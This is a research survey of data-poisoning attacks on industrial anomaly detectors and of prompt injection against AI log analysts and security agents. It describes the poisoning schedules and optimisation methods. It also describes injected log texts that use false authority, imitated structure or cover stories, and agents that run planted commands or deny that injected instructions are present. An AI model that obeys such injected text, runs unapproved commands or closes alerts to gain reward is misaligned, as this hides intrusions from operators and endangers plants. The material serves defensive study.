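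Detectors that keep learning during operation can filter their training data. In the set-up that Kravchik and colleagues study, new data enters the training set only if it raised no alarm. This keeps out false data that changes suddenly but lets gradual changes through. The filter also relies on the detector's own alarms, so it gets weaker as retraining changes what triggers them.

Some systems use a separate test for drift, but an operator probably shouldn't count on it to reveal poisoning. *Online AutoML* (2026) checked whether drift alarms coincided with poisoned samples in traffic from internet-connected devices. When an attacker flipped the labels on training examples, none of the alarms did. When the attacker added noise instead, there was a little overlap, such as 1 of 24 alarms in one configuration without a defence. Tank levels may behave differently from network traffic.

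How much old data the operator keeps also matters. Some detectors store past examples and mix them into every update so that the model does not forget them. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points out that a corrupted example in this store does damage again at each later update. Verified old data should have the opposite effect and pull the model back towards what it first learned as normal. Kravchik and colleagues found some support for this when they retrained on a random mixture of old and new data. The attacker then needed more poison, though the overall findings did not change.

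### A falsehood built up in small steps

In an invented example, a simple detector stores one number, the expected tank level at a certain point in the pumping cycle. Each round of retraining moves this baseline a tenth of the way towards the new reading. The alarm sounds if a reading is more than 5 cm from the baseline. An attacker controls the level sensor and wants to report a level 40 cm below the true one, so that the PLC overfills the tank.

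A reading that is suddenly 40 cm too low would set off the alarm. The attacker therefore reports a level exactly 5 cm below the baseline in every round, and each time the baseline drops by a tenth of that, or 0.5 cm. After 70 rounds it has dropped by 35 cm. A reading that is 40 cm too low is now only 5 cm from the baseline, and no alarm sounds. In general, a falsehood of size *F* passes after

n = (F − τ) / (α × τ)

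rounds, where τ is the alarm limit and α is the share of the gap that the baseline closes each time.

With a limit of 2.5 cm, the baseline moves 0.25 cm per round and has to travel 37.5 cm, which takes 150 rounds. Halving the limit therefore more than doubles the number of rounds the attacker needs, from 70 to 150. If the detector retrains daily, 70 rounds take ten weeks and 150 take about five months. If it retrains weekly, 70 rounds take 16 months and 150 take almost three years.

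A patient attacker still succeeds with either limit. To stop the attack, the operator can cap the total drift by keeping a copy of the original baseline and rejecting any update that would move the detector more than 10 cm from it. With the 5 cm alarm limit, a false reading can then be off by at most 15 cm without raising an alarm. However, a genuine change of more than 10 cm also stops the updates until an engineer checks the tank and approves a new baseline.

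The PLC receives the same false readings as the detector. By the 35th round the sensor reports a level about 22 cm too low, so the PLC is presumably keeping the tank about 22 cm too full. The attacker is therefore physically changing the plant long before the planned overflow, and people might notice.

### The attacker's problem in symbols

A neural-network detector has thousands of adjustable weights, so the attacker can't calculate the poison with a simple division. The autoencoder introduced earlier compares the largest reconstruction gap at each time step, called the *residual*, with the threshold τ. Training adjusts the weights *w* to minimise the total squared reconstruction error. The network processes the data in overlapping stretches, and its *sequence length* is the number of time steps in each stretch.

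In the notation of Kravchik and colleagues, Yᵃ is the attack the intruder plans to carry out later, D_tr the operator's training data, D_p the poison and D_val a set of clean readings for checking the result. The function *g* gives the smallest residual in a window, which is the number that the alarm rule compares with τ. The attacker then has to solve:

choose D_p to minimise L(Yᵃ, w*)

where w* is the *w* that minimises ℒ(D_tr ∪ D_p, w)

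subject to g(D_p, w*) ≤ τ and g(D_val, w*) ≤ τ

In the first line, the attacker minimises the detector's reconstruction error on the planned attack. The second line describes the operator's training. The problem has two levels because the attacker cannot set the weights directly and can only influence them by supplying data for the operator to train on. The first condition is that the poison must not raise an alarm, since the filter would then discard it. The second is that the retrained detector must not raise alarms on ordinary data, since engineers would investigate if false alarms began after every update.

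The second condition limits the attacker because weights that make a nearly empty tank look normal may reconstruct genuine levels badly. The researchers sometimes had to add clean data back because they had "over-poisoned" the model. The overlapping sequences add to the difficulty, since each false reading appears in several of them and has to look plausible in all. The poison must therefore be much longer than the attack it is meant to hide, and it must cover at least one full cycle of a repeating signal.

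The researchers tried two ways of searching for poison. *Interpolation* moves from the normal signal towards the planned attack in the largest steps the detector tolerates. *Back-gradient optimisation* works backwards through the training to estimate how changing the poison would change the final weights. On artificial wave signals, both could eventually get the detector to accept almost any false value within the fixed range its output layer could produce, a limit similar to the 10 cm cap. Many of these tests used several times more poison than original training data.

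### Seven simulated attacks on a water-treatment testbed

The main test used data from the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), a small working plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. Its operators recorded 51 sensor and actuator signals every second, over seven days of normal running and four days with 36 attacks. Kravchik and colleagues chose seven attacks that falsify a tank level. In three, the reported level is too low and the tank overflows, while in the other four it is too high, so the tank runs dry and a pump may be damaged.

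The researchers assumed an attacker who controls one level sensor, knows its past readings, and knows everything about the detector, including its weights and when it retrains. The attacker cannot get into the protected network between the PLC and the SCADA system, so the PLC and the detector always receive the same false value. The researchers justified the assumption of full knowledge by arguing that states often sponsor attacks on industrial systems. An attacker who did not know the retraining schedule could repeat the poisoning at longer intervals.

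The researchers used recordings from the plant rather than running the experiment on the plant itself. The recordings of the attacks contain the false values but not the true levels behind them, so the researchers recreated each attack by altering clean recordings in the same way. The detector monitored only the three or four signals most closely related to each attack. The table shows how many of the seven attacks each method hid within 300 attempts, and how much poison the successful cases needed. One "sample" is a whole stretch of falsified signal, so even one contains many false readings.

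| Sequence length | Hidden by interpolation | Samples needed | Hidden by back-gradient | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 of 7 | 1 to 11 | 6 of 7 | 1 |
| 10 | 6 of 7 | 1 to 31 | 5 of 7 | 1 to 9 |
| 20 | 6 of 7 | 4 to 35 | 5 of 7 | 5 to 21 |
| 30 | 6 of 7 | 5 to 39 | 4 of 7 | 9 to 11 |

The simpler method succeeded more often, although it had done worse on most of the artificial signals. The researchers suggest that real sensors are more loosely related to one another, which favours large steps.

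A lower threshold seems to be the most effective defence tested. The tests used a threshold of 0.2 for four of the attacks and 0.1 for the other three, with each signal scaled so that its normal range is 1 wide. In one of those three, the reported level falls slowly, by a millimetre a second. At 0.2 this attack looked so ordinary that one or two samples were enough to hide it at any sequence length. At 0.1 both methods failed at every length except the shortest. On the SWaT data the threshold could go as low as 0.05 without causing false alarms, but that data covers only eleven days, so it doesn't include the seasonal changes a real plant goes through.

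Longer sequences also helped, and made detection only slightly worse. The average F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct (1 is perfect), fell from 0.846 at length 1 to 0.824 at length 40. The third defence was to run two detectors with different sequence lengths, either of which could sound the alarm. On artificial signals, an attack of moderate size needed 5 samples against the short detector, 3 against the long one and 12 against both together. A somewhat larger attack needed 8, 5 and 62. The pair made poisoning much slower but did not prevent it, and the researchers did not test the pair on the SWaT data.

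### An earlier paper that found the opposite

A year earlier, two of the same researchers had instead found the same kind of detector resilient to all ten relevant attacks (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020). *Can't Boil This Frog* used data from the same testbed and the same two search methods.

None of the ten attacks could be hidden at full size, so the researchers scaled them down and tried again. This worked for four of them. Three needed poisoning, and adding two related sensors to the model stopped it. The fourth needed no poisoning because the smaller attack was already below the detection threshold, and lowering that threshold to 0.1 exposed it.

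Neither of the later papers explains the change, but the most important difference between the set-ups is probably how the researchers constructed the attacks. In 2020 they used the false values from the recordings, which were often far outside anything the detector had seen. On a scale where normal readings ran from 0 to 1, one false tank level reached 1.814, and two attacks on a flow sensor were more than 20 units out of range. The 2021 paper left out the attacks on flow and pressure sensors and rebuilt the remaining seven from clean data, changing no reading by more than the full width of the normal range. False values could then stay inside the range or much closer to it. In both papers, tests on artificial signals showed that such values are easier to hide.

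The search also started from different values. In 2020 the researchers did not know the true levels during the recorded attacks, so they had to start from values derived from the attack itself. In 2021 they knew the true levels because they had built the attacks.

Two other explanations, sequence length and the number of sensors, look less likely. The 2020 detector used a sequence length of two, which was the easiest to poison in the 2021 paper, so it should have been the weaker one. Two of the attacks that failed in 2020, even when scaled down, used the same four signals as the 2021 attacks that succeeded with one or two samples. The 2021 set-up seems more realistic in one important respect, since an attacker who controls a sensor knows its true reading. But the 2020 result suggests that it is hard to use poisoning to hide readings well outside the normal range.

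### When the plant reacts to the poison

Recorded data cannot react to a false reading the way a real plant does. In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) therefore repeated the work on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that control engineers have long used as a benchmark. The plant has 41 measurements and twenty controllers that keep it stable, and it shuts down if a pressure, temperature or level goes beyond a safety limit. The simulated attacker falsifies one flow sensor and tries to cause a shutdown in a different part of the plant after the false readings have ended, so that the cause is hard to trace.

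The controllers made this difficult even before any poisoning. They corrected small and medium falsifications of the data, and large ones triggered an immediate and obvious shutdown. After an extensive search, the researchers found four attacks that were too large for the controllers to correct but too small to trigger an immediate shutdown.

Poisoning created two further problems for the attacker. The poison was a milder version of the attack, so the controllers reacted to it too. Valves moved, other signals jumped, and the detector raised alarms because the combination looked wrong. In one of the attacks, the researchers found that poisoning made the plant more likely to shut down, even under smaller manipulations than before, so the poison could cause the shutdown too early.

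The researchers got round this with two extra models. The first predicted how the other signals would respond to a false reading, and the second predicted whether the plant would shut down. They trained and tested the shutdown model on between 518 and 19,537 simulated cases per attack. A real intruder cannot practise like this on a working plant and would need an accurate simulation of it.

The poisoning worked with these models. Before poisoning, the detector raised 276, 349, 73 and 133 alerts during the four attacks. After 11, 5, 4 and 4 poisoning samples respectively, it raised none during three of the attacks and 71 during the other. Those 71 came just before the shutdown, too late to be of much use. The researchers used only interpolation here because back-gradient optimisation had become too erratic. They also ran the detector on recorded signals afterwards, not on the live process.

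Kravchik and colleagues also tested how much the attacker needs to know about the detector, again on artificial signals. They took the poison from 32 successful cases and tried it on detectors that differed only in the algorithm used for training. It still worked in 13 cases with one algorithm and in 9 with another. Poison designed for short sequences usually worked on detectors with longer ones, but rarely the other way round. When the defender used a different type of neural network, all 70 attempts failed, although the poison made the attack look less unusual. A plant may therefore gain some protection by running two different kinds of detector or keeping its detector's design secret. The figures probably overstate this protection, because the researchers did not try to design poison for both kinds at once.

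### Contaminated archives

The attackers in these experiments calculated their poison carefully, but Ozbek and colleagues studied a cruder problem, in which attack records end up in the archive as normal data. They trained eleven detectors offline on SWaT data and added attack records equal to 1% to 10% of the clean training set. No filter removed them. One percent of the full training set is roughly 46 minutes of recording.

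The table shows the F1 scores of seven of the detectors on clean data and the largest fall under any of the contamination tests.

| Detector | How it judges a reading | F1 when clean | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence autoencoder (LSTM) | Reconstructs a stretch of 30 time steps | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | Compares its surroundings with those of its neighbours | 0.876 | 0.660 |
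| Plain autoencoder | Reconstructs one time step | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbours | Measures its distance to similar training examples | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| One-class support vector machine | Draws a boundary around normal data | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| Principal component analysis | Reconstructs from the main patterns in the data | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Isolation forest | Counts how few random splits isolate it | 0.733 | 0.000 |

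Several of the best detectors on clean data were among the worst after contamination. At 1% contamination, the sequence autoencoder's F1 score dropped from 0.881 to about 0.44. Detectors that look for similar examples are vulnerable because a few attack records in the reference set make later attacks of the same kind look familiar. So few records have little effect on methods that summarise the whole data set.

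A detector can withstand contaminated training data and still miss many attacks. The isolation forest performed no worse after contamination, but it missed 42% of the attack readings even when its training data was clean. With clean data, principal component analysis missed 31% and the sequence autoencoder missed 20%. Operators who trust their archived data might prefer the autoencoder, while those with poor records might choose principal component analysis.

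The study used data from one testbed and did not try to find the most damaging poison. It also set each detector's threshold with clean, labelled examples of attacks, which few plants have. Adding random noise to normal records did little harm, but the researchers tested only one strength of noise. Still, an intrusion that nobody noticed last year may be in the archive as normal data, and retraining on it could poison the detector without any skill from the attacker.

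### Power grids, network traffic and shared models

The evidence for power grids is thin. Kellerer, Sánchez and colleagues in the energy-systems security group at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology tested intrusion detectors for industrial protocols and reported the results in an undated poster, *How can industrial protocols be protected, and ML-based IDS robustness tested?* One model's score fell from 98.86 on clean data to 92.39 with 1% of the data poisoned and 68.44 with 4%. The poster does not identify the metric. A combination of three models fell almost as far, to 68.28, so using several models does not automatically help.

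Poisoning can take much less data when the detector classifies network traffic. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misclassify any input with a particular feature. Their detector examined summaries of network connections, and an unusual value in one field, such as the time between packets, triggered the backdoor. For some timing fields, poisoning 0.001% of the training data, or one record in 100,000, made the backdoor work reliably. Fields that measured packet rates needed considerably more. Performance on clean traffic hardly changed, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the backdoor.

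This is a far smaller share than in the water-plant experiments, probably because a traffic classifier learns from labelled examples and the attacker only has to link one odd value to the label "harmless". A process detector has no labels to corrupt, and a false tank level has to fit the flows and pump states around it. However, the attacker needs access to the classifier's training set, which is usually the vendor's if the product was bought.

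Spelter and colleagues also propose a way to find such backdoors. The defender trains a second model on a small set of trusted data, changes one field at a time and looks for changes that the two models react to differently. When the researchers poisoned the field for connection length, it stood out clearly. In another test, the poisoned field came a close second to a related one. An engineer would have to investigate both, but that is much easier than checking more than 80 fields. Once the defender knows the trigger, they can remove the suspect records and retrain, or disable the parts of the network that respond to it.

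Small utilities may have too little data to train a good detector alone. Federated learning lets several organisations train a shared model by exchanging model updates instead of raw data, but a compromised member can send poisoned updates to the rest. *BRFID* (Muallem, Kausar and colleagues, 2026) tested a group of three in which one member flipped 60% of its training labels. That member's own accuracy fell from 99.96% to 84.33%, while the shared model stayed stable without any special defence. However, *BRFID* pooled the members' decision trees, so the result may not apply to the usual method of averaging model weights.

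Averaging did much worse in a simulation of microgrids, small local grids that can disconnect from the main one. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Multi-Agent Optimization Framework for Cyber-Secure Interconnected Microgrids* (2026) reports that it failed badly when some members sent poisoned updates. A rule that gave less weight to members with poor detection, especially those that raised constant false alarms, held up better. A utility that joins such a scheme should therefore ask how the scheme combines updates. Even under this rule, a member that hides just one kind of attack and otherwise performs well might keep most of its weight.

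### Is it easier to evade a detector than to poison it?

Whether AI defences create new ways to attack critical infrastructure depends mainly on where the attacker is. Evasion is hard for an intruder who controls only a field sensor, because the same false value has to make the PLC act wrongly and still look normal to the detector.

An intruder who can change the data on its way from the PLC to the SCADA system has a much easier task. The intruder can send the detector harmless values while the PLC receives different ones, or while attacking the equipment directly. Erba and Tippenhauer (2020), in *No Need to Know Physics*, tested this on four detectors that other researchers had presented at leading security conferences. Three failed against simple tricks such as replaying old readings. In some cases a constant value hid the attack completely, although a person looking at the same data could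 have seen that something was wrong.

These detectors did not use neural networks, and the attacker did not need to understand the physics of the plant. Erba and Tippenhauer conclude that the detectors had not reliably learned the physics either. For example, one published design they describe examines each sensor separately, so it cannot detect that a steady tank level contradicts a strong inflow. The fourth detector withstood the attacks.

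Defenders can train a detector on examples of evasion. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, generated about 112,000 altered attack readings from SWaT data, added them to normal data and trained new classifiers. They report 95% accuracy on real attack data that they had not used directly in training. But they had made the altered readings from that same data, so the test data was not entirely new to the model. About 88% of the test readings were normal, so 95% is only about seven points better than a detector that never raises an alarm.

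Evasion is therefore usually easier for an attacker already inside the control network. Online poisoning makes most sense for a fairly unusual attacker who has long-term control of a sensor and knows the detector in detail but cannot get past the PLC. An intruder in the office network, however, may be able to reach the exported files and contaminate the archive without controlling any sensor.

### From the laboratory to a working plant

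None of these experiments poisoned a detector in a running plant. Kravchik and colleagues considered using a physical testbed for the 2022 study but decided against it, because they needed hundreds or thousands of trials and some of the attacks could have caused overheating or overflow. Their experiments show that poisoning is possible, but not how often a real attacker would succeed.

Poisoning a real detector would be harder, partly because it is likely to monitor more than four signals. The attacker would also have to keep up the false readings through many updates while the plant reacted to them, and wear, weather or maintenance could undo some of the poisoning in the meantime. Computing power is probably not much of an obstacle. On a small rented server in 2021, one attempt at calculating poison for artificial signals took between 28 and 84 seconds, so 300 attempts would take at most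 about seven hours.

Online poisoning is more a way to defeat a defence than a new route into the plant. Anyone who can falsify the sensor can already mislead the PLC, so poisoning a process detector removes the warning but gives that attacker no new control over the pump. For that one attack, the plant is then roughly as exposed as it would have been without a detector, and worse off only if staff have dropped other checks because they trust the detector.

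Checking the training data with another anomaly score may not catch the poisoning. *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (2026) covers a related case where engineers use plant data to design a controller. It describes poisoning that worsens the controller's performance without changing the data's anomaly scores, even for data the attacker had not seen when preparing the attack. A check can therefore miss the poisoning completely if the attacker knows in advance how it works.

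A measurement that does not pass through the sensor is harder to falsify. In the invented example, if the detector retrained daily and an engineer read a gauge on the side of the tank once a week, the gauge and the screen would soon differ by 10 or 20 cm. The engineer would see the difference whatever the detector had learned. Kravchik and colleagues warn that a second electronic sensor is a less reliable check, because the two sensors often share a location and a supplier, and an attacker may be able to falsify both.

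## Misleading an AI analyst through logs and files

An attacker may be able to mislead an AI analyst with text injected through a single failed login, whereas poisoning a process detector may take months of control over a sensor. In studies, mostly from 2026, injected text succeeded between zero and 96% of the time, depending on the model, the wording and the task.

### Why logs are unusual input

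A log records what happened on a computer, and whoever caused the event supplies part of the record. When someone fails to log in to a water utility's remote-access page, the server records the time and the address the connection came from, but the visitor supplies the username. Outsiders also choose the web addresses they request, the browser name they send and the subject lines of their emails.

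Pandey and Bhujang (2026) explain in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that security logs collect hostile requests by design, so an attacker can get text to an AI analyst that reads the logs just by sending a request. In contrast, an attacker who hides instructions on a web page has to hope that the victim's model will visit the page. A single request can carry both an attempted break-in and a sentence that plays the attempt down.

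Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* that an attacker's text stays in storage and takes effect when an analyst later asks the model about the log entries containing it. The attacker may have disconnected long before then.

Google and the developers of the AI assistant OpenClaw have already had to fix flaws of this type. Conference Intel's *Read Between The Logs* reports the one in Gemini Cloud Assist, Google's AI helper for cloud customers. PointGuard AI, a security vendor, describes the one in OpenClaw, where people without an account could get long passages of text into the logs.

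Security staff seem well aware of the problem. In interviews for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), many SOC practitioners brought up prompt injection and data poisoning without being asked. One, who tests defences by playing the attacker, said, "Most data now goes through an LLM, so that's where hackers go." Another warned that running the model on the organisation's own server does not remove the threat. Hospitals and utilities may well prefer such a server because it keeps patient records and plant data in-house, but the injected text still arrives with the logs.

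### From a failed login to a human decision

A log entry goes through several stages before anyone acts on it. At the water utility, the path might look like this:

1. *Event.* An outsider types a sentence into the username field. The server refuses the login and records the sentence.
2. *Collection.* The utility's security information and event management (SIEM) system, a database that gathers logs from many machines, stores the entry. It may shorten or reformat the field, which can break the injected text.
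3. *Detection.* Rules and statistical detectors pick out suspicious events and group them into alerts. They cannot follow instructions, so the sentence has no special effect on them.
4. *Analysis.* The AI analyst receives an alert with the log entries behind it and returns a label, a summary or a recommendation. The sentence can mislead the model at this stage.
5. *Decision.* A person reads the model's output and either closes the alert or escalates it. Someone who sees only the summary has no way of knowing what it left out.

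When detectors filter log entries first, few reach the model. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated the network of a large technology company, where 422,509 events a day produced 4,732 signals from detectors and only 85 alerts for the model to read. An attacker's text normally reaches the model only if the event containing it already looked suspicious. This filter hardly hinders an attacker who wants to hide a break-in, because the text can be in the same events that raise the alarm. A tool that summarises all recent logs doesn't have this filter.

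An error in tier-1 triage, the first stage of human or automated review, is also hard to reverse. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes this stage as handling most of the alert volume and either closing or escalating each alert. Staff have little reason to reopen an alert that the AI analyst has closed.

The attacker may want one of three outcomes. In a *hidden alert*, the model labels a real intrusion as harmless or leaves it out of the summary. As with a poisoned detector, the attacker becomes harder to catch but gains no new access.

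In a *false trail*, the model's output describes something that did not happen or names the wrong source. The security company LevelBlue demonstrated this with web-server logs. The model's summary apparently gave a source address that the attacker had made up. Staff might waste a day on such a report, or block a contractor who needs remote access to the plant.

An *unwanted action* is possible only with a defensive agent. It is the most serious outcome, and the only one in which the defensive tool clearly becomes a new way in, because the attacker may gain access to a machine that was previously out of reach.

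### Forty-eight combinations on one small model

Pandey and Bhujang ran the most detailed published comparison of injected texts and defences, in May 2026. They tested GPT-4o mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024, on artificial logs. Each test used 200 entries, of which 120 recorded attacks such as password guessing and 80 were harmless. The researchers added text to one field of every attack entry, always a field that an outsider could fill in. They tried four kinds of text:

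- *Direct overrides* order the model to disregard its instructions.
- *False authority* claims that someone in the SOC has already cleared the entry.
- *Imitated structure* copies the formatting that marks the end of a log and adds a made-up conclusion.
- *Disguised text* looks like encoded data.

The model had to label each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. The researchers repeated each task with no defence and with each of three defences, for 48 combinations in all. The first defence put labelled tags around every field and told the model that the contents were untrusted. The second also removed suspicious phrases. The third used the tags and allowed the model only a few fixed answers. The table shows the share of attack entries in which the text succeeded.

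| Defence | Labels, false authority | Summaries, imitated structure | Recommendations, false authority | Average of all texts and tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 34% | 26.6% |
| Tags | 15% | 75% | 11% | 17.3% |
| Tags and phrase filter | 22% | 27% | 21% | 13.2% |
| Tags and fixed answers | 33% | 38% | 20% | 11.8% |

Direct overrides, the best-known kind of prompt injection, never made a model label an attack as harmless, but they succeeded in up to 15% of cases when the target was a summary. Developers have probably trained models specifically to ignore such orders.

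Summaries were the weakest point. Without a defence, imitated structure misled the model in 96% of cases, although the model never produced an explicit "harmless" label. Most of these summaries omitted the attack, described it mildly or concluded that no action was needed. A quality check that only counted wrong labels would have missed them all. This is a problem for a SOC, because staff use summaries to avoid reading the original entries.

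The averages overstate how well the defences work, because they include disguised text, which never worked, and an attacker would not choose among the four kinds of text at random. Fixed answers had the best average of the defences, but the most effective kind of text for each task still succeeded against them in 33% of labels, 38% of summaries and 20% of recommendations.

Adding defences did not always help. Against false claims of authority, labels were wrong twice as often with fixed answers as with tags alone, a gap well outside the margin of error of 7 to 9 percentage points. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that limiting the answers comes too late, because the model has already processed the false claim and given it weight.

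They also built a simple simulator based on earlier research on prompt injection and compared it with the real model. The simulator predicted that direct overrides would succeed 92% of the time without a defence, but the real rate for labels was zero. Results from one generation of models can evidently be a poor guide to the next, so the results for GPT-4o mini may not hold for later models either.

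### Why the success rates differ so much

Karanjai and colleagues reported much higher rates in July. They tested three commercial models on 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of which contained injected text. The injected text was meant to conceal activity, create false alarms, extract information or take over the model's output. On average, 83.4% of the attacks succeeded, rising to 88.2% against the most vulnerable model. When the researchers spread the text over several entries to get past filters that examine one entry at a time, 76.4% still worked.

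Karanjai and colleagues then combined input filters, a more careful prompt and output checks, which cut the share of attacks that succeeded by about 90%, to 8.4%. This was a larger reduction than any single defence achieved in the Watchtower study, but the comparison is rough because the two studies used different texts and models.

The Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* reports a much lower average attack success rate of 16.1% across 2,250 runs on five open models. The system under test first searched a store of logs and passed the relevant ones to the model. This step may have made the poisoned entry less prominent.

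A success rate per attempt also means different things for different goals. Suppose an attacker wants to plant a false trail or trigger an unwanted action, and each attempt works with probability *r*. One success in *n* attempts is enough, and its probability is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

At the 8.4% that remained after layered defences, ten attempts would give the attacker a 58% chance. Hiding an intrusion is different, because most intrusions raise several alerts and the attacker has to hide every one. For *k* alerts the probability is

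rᵏ

With three alerts, this is 58% at the undefended rate of 83.4%, but only about 1 in 1,700 at 8.4%. Both formulas assume that the attempts are independent, which they probably are not, since a text that fools a model once is likely to fool it again. Still, imperfect defences seem to protect much better against an attacker who must hide several alerts than against one who needs to succeed only once.

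### Newer models and plausible cover stories

Canale's November 2026 experiment used two more recent models, the small and cheap Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and a version of Gemini 4 set to do little reasoning. Both had instructions to treat every field as untrusted. Canale first added fixed texts that resembled orders. Flash-Lite closed one attack case because of them, and Gemini 4 closed none.

A more flexible attacker did better. Canale had another model write text for the fields an intruder controls, look at the verdict and try again. The texts that worked gave a plausible, routine cover story for the suspicious activity, such as an authorised repair.

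| | Flash-Lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack cases tested | 46 | 28 |
| Closed without any added text | 19 | 4 |
| Share of the rest closed after one attempt | 22% | 17% |
| Share of the rest closed after all attempts | 56% (eight attempts) | 17% (four attempts) |
| The same, when only confident verdicts on lower-risk alerts could close a case | 30% | 8% |

On the first attempt, the two models were about equally easy to fool. The percentages correspond to roughly six of 27 cases and four of 24, too few to show a real difference. Repeated attempts helped the attacker only against Flash-Lite, though Gemini 4 faced half as many. The stronger model's clearest advantage was making fewer mistakes when nobody was trying to deceive it.

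A cover story gives the model false evidence rather than an instruction, so it is arguably not prompt injection. The model reaches the wrong conclusion from that evidence, as a human analyst might. Telling the model to treat a field as data doesn't help when the data is false. The model would need to check the story against a source the intruder cannot write to, such as the utility's list of approved maintenance work.

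Canale's attacker saw each verdict, whereas a real intruder would have to guess it from the SOC's behaviour. It also controlled details such as the name and location of a running program, which an intruder can usually do only from a machine inside the network, not from the login page.

In a separate run with no deception, the models cut false alarms from about 33 a day to around three, but they also hid many attacks. The detection system had found 39 attacks before the model saw any alerts. Flash-Lite left 17 of them with no open alert, and Gemini 4 left 12. An operator who tests an AI analyst only with injected text would miss this larger source of error.

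Training a model in-house can make the problem worse. Canale trained a small open model, of the kind an operator might run on its own server, by rewarding its verdicts. Let *p* be the model's estimate that an alert is a real attack. Closing the alert earned one point if it was a false alarm and cost one point if it was an attack, so the expected reward was (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p. Sending the alert to a person earned half a point for an attack and nothing for a false alarm, or 0.5p on average. Closing therefore pays better whenever

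1 − 2p > 0.5p, which means p < 0.4

A model that learned this rule would close an alert to which it assigned a 39% chance of being an attack. When the kind of attack was new to it, the model wrongly closed 36% of attack alerts before this training and 43% to 86% after it, across six runs. Canale offers the reward rule as a possible but unproven explanation. If it is correct, an attacker's cover story only has to create moderate doubt for such a model to close the alert.

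The rest of the system can make up for much of this. In Canale's complete design, alerts with a high risk score went straight to people, and related events raised alerts on several accounts or machines at once. Of 127 detected attacks, 102 reached a person whatever the model decided. The attacker who used cover stories targeted seven others and hid none of them. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert in two of these cases, but another alert about the same attack stayed open each time. Seven cases is a small sample. In three later simulations with no such attacker, the model hid four of the 23 attacks that depended on its decision.

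### Agents that act on what they read

The risk changes when the model can run commands. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested agents that read cloud logs to diagnose and repair faults. These are maintenance agents, but a defensive agent investigating an intrusion has much the same access. Shah wrote 32 attack texts across five types of log and ran each one five times on each of eight models in April, for 160 trials per model. The test system intercepted every command, so none took effect.

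| Model | Tried to run the planted command when allowed to make repairs | Did so when told only to investigate | Trials in which it recognised the attack, out of 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 15 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 14 |
| Devstral 2 | 15.6% | 0% | 16 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 128 |
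| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 115 |

Adding one sentence to the prompt that told the agent not to carry out repairs stopped nearly all the attacks on seven of the eight models. Of the defences in these studies, it takes the least effort and is among the most effective. But it reduces the agent to something like an AI analyst, and Llama failed to follow it in almost a third of trials. To reliably prevent the agent from running commands, an operator has to remove its ability to run them.

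A model could recognise an attack and still act unsafely. Sonnet never ran a planted command, but in 19.4% of trials it tried a dangerous command of its own. It tried none when Shah gave it harmless logs, so the injected text probably influenced it indirectly. Opus's results are harder to interpret, because it tried dangerous commands about as often with harmless logs (18%) as with attacks (15.6%). Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes spotted a suspicious part of a command, removed it and tried to run the rest.

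The most effective texts looked like ordinary repair notes. In five trials of each, GPT-4o never followed one crude text and always followed another that resembled a standard procedure. This is consistent with Canale's finding about cover stories. Llama tried dangerous commands in 44% of trials with harmless logs, so it seems to have treated almost any repair note as an instruction.

Microsoft's filter and an open-source one each caught 1 of the 32 texts. Google's caught none, and Amazon's did not inspect this type of data. The filters could detect the same texts on their own, but not among timestamps and error messages. Shah reported the result to Google, which replied that such bypasses were outside the scope of its reward programme.

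An agent also reads the replies of the machines it examines. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning, 2025) showed that a hostile web server could hijack an agent testing its security and potentially gain access to the agent's system. An agent at the water utility could face the same danger when connecting to an infected computer to investigate it.

### The "Friendly Fire" experiment

In the experiment behind the AI Now Institute's argument against defensive agents, Milanov and Khlaaf hid the text in files instead of logs. They added a harmful program to a copy of a widely used open-source library, along with text that made the program look like part of a normal security check. When it was asked to test the library's security, the agent ran the program without seeking approval.

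The attack worked on Anthropic's Claude Code with three models (Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8) and on OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. Both agents were in a mode where a second AI system approves commands that look safe and refers only risky ones to a person. The Hacker News (2026) points out that users have to turn this mode on, but both companies present it as safer than letting an agent act without restrictions.

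Milanov and Khlaaf wrote the text for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked on the other models without changes. In some runs the newer, more capable models noted that the program did not match the code it supposedly came from, but ran it anyway. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the library contained injected instructions, both said it did not.

The researchers say they repeated the attack successfully many times but give no success rate, so the result cannot be compared with Shah's percentages. The experiment stopped as soon as the program ran, without trying to reach other machines or escape from a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can access. The AI Now Institute argues that sandboxes also have flaws, and cites two in Claude Code's. An attacker would still have to find and exploit such a flaw to escape.

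The institute told Anthropic and OpenAI about the findings and offered to help reproduce the attack, although the attack fell outside the companies' official policies for reporting flaws. Neither company seems to have responded publicly at the time, and neither had answered questions when ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against* appeared. The researchers note that Claude Code had stopped a much cruder injection in another library, so it does have some protection.

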